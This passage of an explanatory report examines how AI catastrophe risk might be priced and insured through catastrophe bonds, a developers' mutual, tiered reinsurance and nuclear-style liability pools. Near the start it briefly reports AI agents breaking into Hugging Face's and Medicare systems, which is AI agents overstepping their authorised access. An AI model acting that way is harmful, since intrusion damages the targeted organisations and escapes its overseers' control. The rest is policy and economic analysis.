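| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set sum | Whoever collects the insurers' claims | Companies argue over which losses count as AI losses | A developer can suffer a large loss alone and get nothing, or collect after a rival's accident |

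The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A bond that paid whenever an agent broke into another organisation's systems would have paid in full. One that required a court award would have paid nothing by December, because California had only just sued. A bond tied to an industry index with a $1 billion threshold would probably not have paid either. The prices of these three bonds would therefore reflect the chances of three different events.

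Who receives the bond's payout affects how soon investors hear about an event. A developer that receives the money has a reason to report the event promptly, but if the money goes straight to the victims, the developer gains nothing from reporting and may prefer to wait. Even without such a bond, OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian authorities about the Medicare break-in after discovering it.

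AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers. A measured event would move the collateral into a locked account, and a court would later decide who gets it. Investors could reclaim money after a harmless event, but only once the lawsuit was over.

### When investors' money gets stuck or leaves

Investors call money in such an account trapped collateral. Suppose a dispute over the $400 million bond begins just before the bond matures and lasts four years. The collateral still earns 4% in Treasury bills, but the developer no longer pays the 3% spread. Investors who could have earned that spread on another bond miss out on income equal to 12% of their principal, even if they win the case. If they expect a 5% chance per year of such a dispute, they will want another 0.6 percentage points of spread, which raises the price from 3% to 3.6% although an accident is no more likely.

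Investors in a catastrophe bond pay in full at the start, like buyers of an event contract, so they don't face margin calls. But getting their money back doesn't show that they priced the risk correctly. If the true chance of the bond being triggered is 3% a year, investors who charged for only a 1% chance still have a 91% chance of getting all their money back after three years.

Capital may also leave after an accident, as it does in Shleifer and Vishny's model when clients react to losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism. Airlines and builders whose loans required terrorism cover couldn't get it, and flights and major construction projects stopped, according to Trout and colleagues. If a first AI accident doubled the spread on other developers' bonds from 3% to 6%, investors might have raised their estimate of the danger from 1% to 2%, or the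 few who remained might still estimate it at 1% but demand a spread six times that, instead of three.

Developers also know much more about their models than investors do. Those with the worst private test results gain the most from buying cover at an average price. Investors who foresee this raise the price for everyone, and the safest developers may then decide the cover isn't worth buying.

For this reason, Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal the price of AI risk. Before the sale, someone has to carry out a costly assessment of the developer, and investors will rely on it. AI Frontiers replies, in effect, that the sale would force developers to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. This would help if investors refused to buy without them, but the price can't reflect a flaw that both investors and auditors missed.

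### How the proposals differ

AI Frontiers would add a surcharge to each bond's coupon based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score for the developer's safety practices. A safer developer would pay less, which gives it a reason to improve. But because the surcharge would follow a formula, the coupon could also fall because the developer had learned to score well on the index without becoming safer.

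A looser design, sometimes called an AI risk bond, would let each developer define its own trigger for failures of current models. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safeguards, and investors would demand a higher return if the rating was poor or the trigger was vague. The developer might know better than a regulator what could go wrong, but investors could no longer compare developers directly, because each bond would cover a different event.

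*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rest. Market prices would exist mainly for the smaller losses, so the government would have to decide what to charge for covering a catastrophe.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether insurance would make accidents less likely. A developer with cover has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can offset this by inspecting the developer, funding safety research or refusing cover. Trout concludes that insurance can do more good than harm for catastrophes, because competition and ordinary lawsuits give developers too little reason to prevent them. He would require developers to buy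 cover for catastrophes only, preferably from one specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. He would ban pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them, because a developer could use one to satisfy the law by paying premiums to itself.

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual of AI developers, combined with conventional insurers, catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee. Trout is the lead author of this proposal and sole author of the 2025 one, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements of a mutual. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, although he says it did not fund the 2025 work.

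| Proposal | Who bears catastrophic losses | What sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe bonds | Investors | Investors' demands plus a surcharge from the safety index |
| AI risk bonds | Investors | Investors' demands, guided by auditors' ratings |
| Stetler's three tiers | Mostly the government | Private insurers for small losses, the government for large ones |
| Trout's mandate | A specialised insurer or mutual | The insurer's own assessment |
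| Developers' mutual with other layers | Developers, then investors and the government | The mutual's assessment, with a market price for any part sold as bonds |

All five depend on liability law to some extent, because a developer that expects no legal claims has little reason to insure against them. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, it was still unresolved in the autumn whether American developers should get protection from liability.

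### The nuclear precedents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges compensation for people harmed by an accident at an American nuclear plant. Trout and colleagues put the first layer of compensation, from ordinary insurers, at about $500 million, and the second, from the owners of all reactors together, at about $13 billion. The second figure looks dated, because in 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised each owner's maximum to about $158 million per reactor per accident, or about $15 billion in total for some 95 reactors.

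In their account the government covers the third layer, but the law itself caps the owners' liability at the first two layers and commits Congress only to deciding what further help is needed.

The second layer guarantees some money for victims without anyone having to estimate how likely a meltdown is, so it doesn't produce a price for the risk. Owners pay nothing into it beforehand. If an accident costs more than the first layer can pay, each owner owes an equal share per reactor, up to the maximum, however safe its own plant is.

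If five AI developers had to raise $13 billion after an accident, each would pay $2.6 billion. Anthropic could afford that easily, but the $13 billion would cover only 0.13% of the cost of the $10 trillion pandemic in the earlier example.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that Trout and colleagues take as their model, mainly insures its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant, the cost of decontamination and lost power sales. In past annual reports, the utility Southern Company listed $1.5 billion of such property cover from NEIL per plant, and up to $1.25 billion more for nuclear accidents. An exact copy for AI would pay a developer for a ruined data centre but not the people its model had injured, so the developers' mutual would have to cover liability as well.

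Nuclear operators also inspect one another. In 1979 a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant damaged the whole industry's reputation. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at every plant. AI developers have a similar reason to care about each other's accidents, but inspectors can find and count reactors more easily than copies of a model.

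### Would a mutual's members set an honest price?

A mutual gives its members a financial reason to watch one another. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion, five members share the bill equally, and one of them can lower its yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. That would save the member an average of $100 million a year if it bore the full cost itself. In the mutual, it saves only $20 million, but each of the other four members also saves $20 million.

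The careless member therefore has less reason to improve, but the other members would together gain $80 million a year if it did. The best argument for a mutual is that they have this incentive and the means to act on it. They can spend part of the gain on inspections, and they can threaten to raise the careless member's contribution or expel it. Their engineers build similar models, so they are better able than a hedge fund to recognise a dangerous test result.

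The inspections would be hard to arrange because the members compete. OpenAI would not want Anthropic's engineers to examine an unreleased model. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and forbid them to share what they learn, but its members would then benefit less from each other's expertise.

All the members would like the price to be low, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from it. A high contribution costs them money, and if it became public, shareholders and regulators would see that the industry considers itself dangerous. The riskiest member would also prefer equal contributions to ones based on risk.

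If the members of a mutual have to pay every claim in full, setting premiums too low only delays their payments. But suppose a mutual has five members, each member's payment is capped at $2 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance per year of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the members' expected share is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. The public bears the other 99%, so even a mutual that set its premiums honestly would charge its members for only 1% of the expected harm.

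Outside reinsurers could keep the mutual from underpricing the part of the risk it covers. If they took a tenth of every claim in return for a tenth of every contribution, they would lose money whenever the price was too low, and they could refuse to take part. Selling a slice of the same risk as a catastrophe bond would have a similar effect and produce a public price. Bond investors would know less than the members, but they could see that the members had kept most of the risk. A mutual that sold part of its risk would probably produce a better price than a mutual or a bond alone, but only for losses below the cap.

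### Charging for extinction in advance

None of these arrangements can compensate anyone after extinction. A government could instead charge developers for the risk beforehand and give the money to the people who bear it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.005% a year, or an expected 390,000 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. At $1 million per life, developers would owe $390 billion a year, almost six times Anthropic's annualized revenue for its latest quarter.

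Using the AI experts' median forecast of 3% would raise the charge to about $3.1 trillion. No record of claims could show which forecast was right, so the official who chose the forecasters would in effect set the charge.
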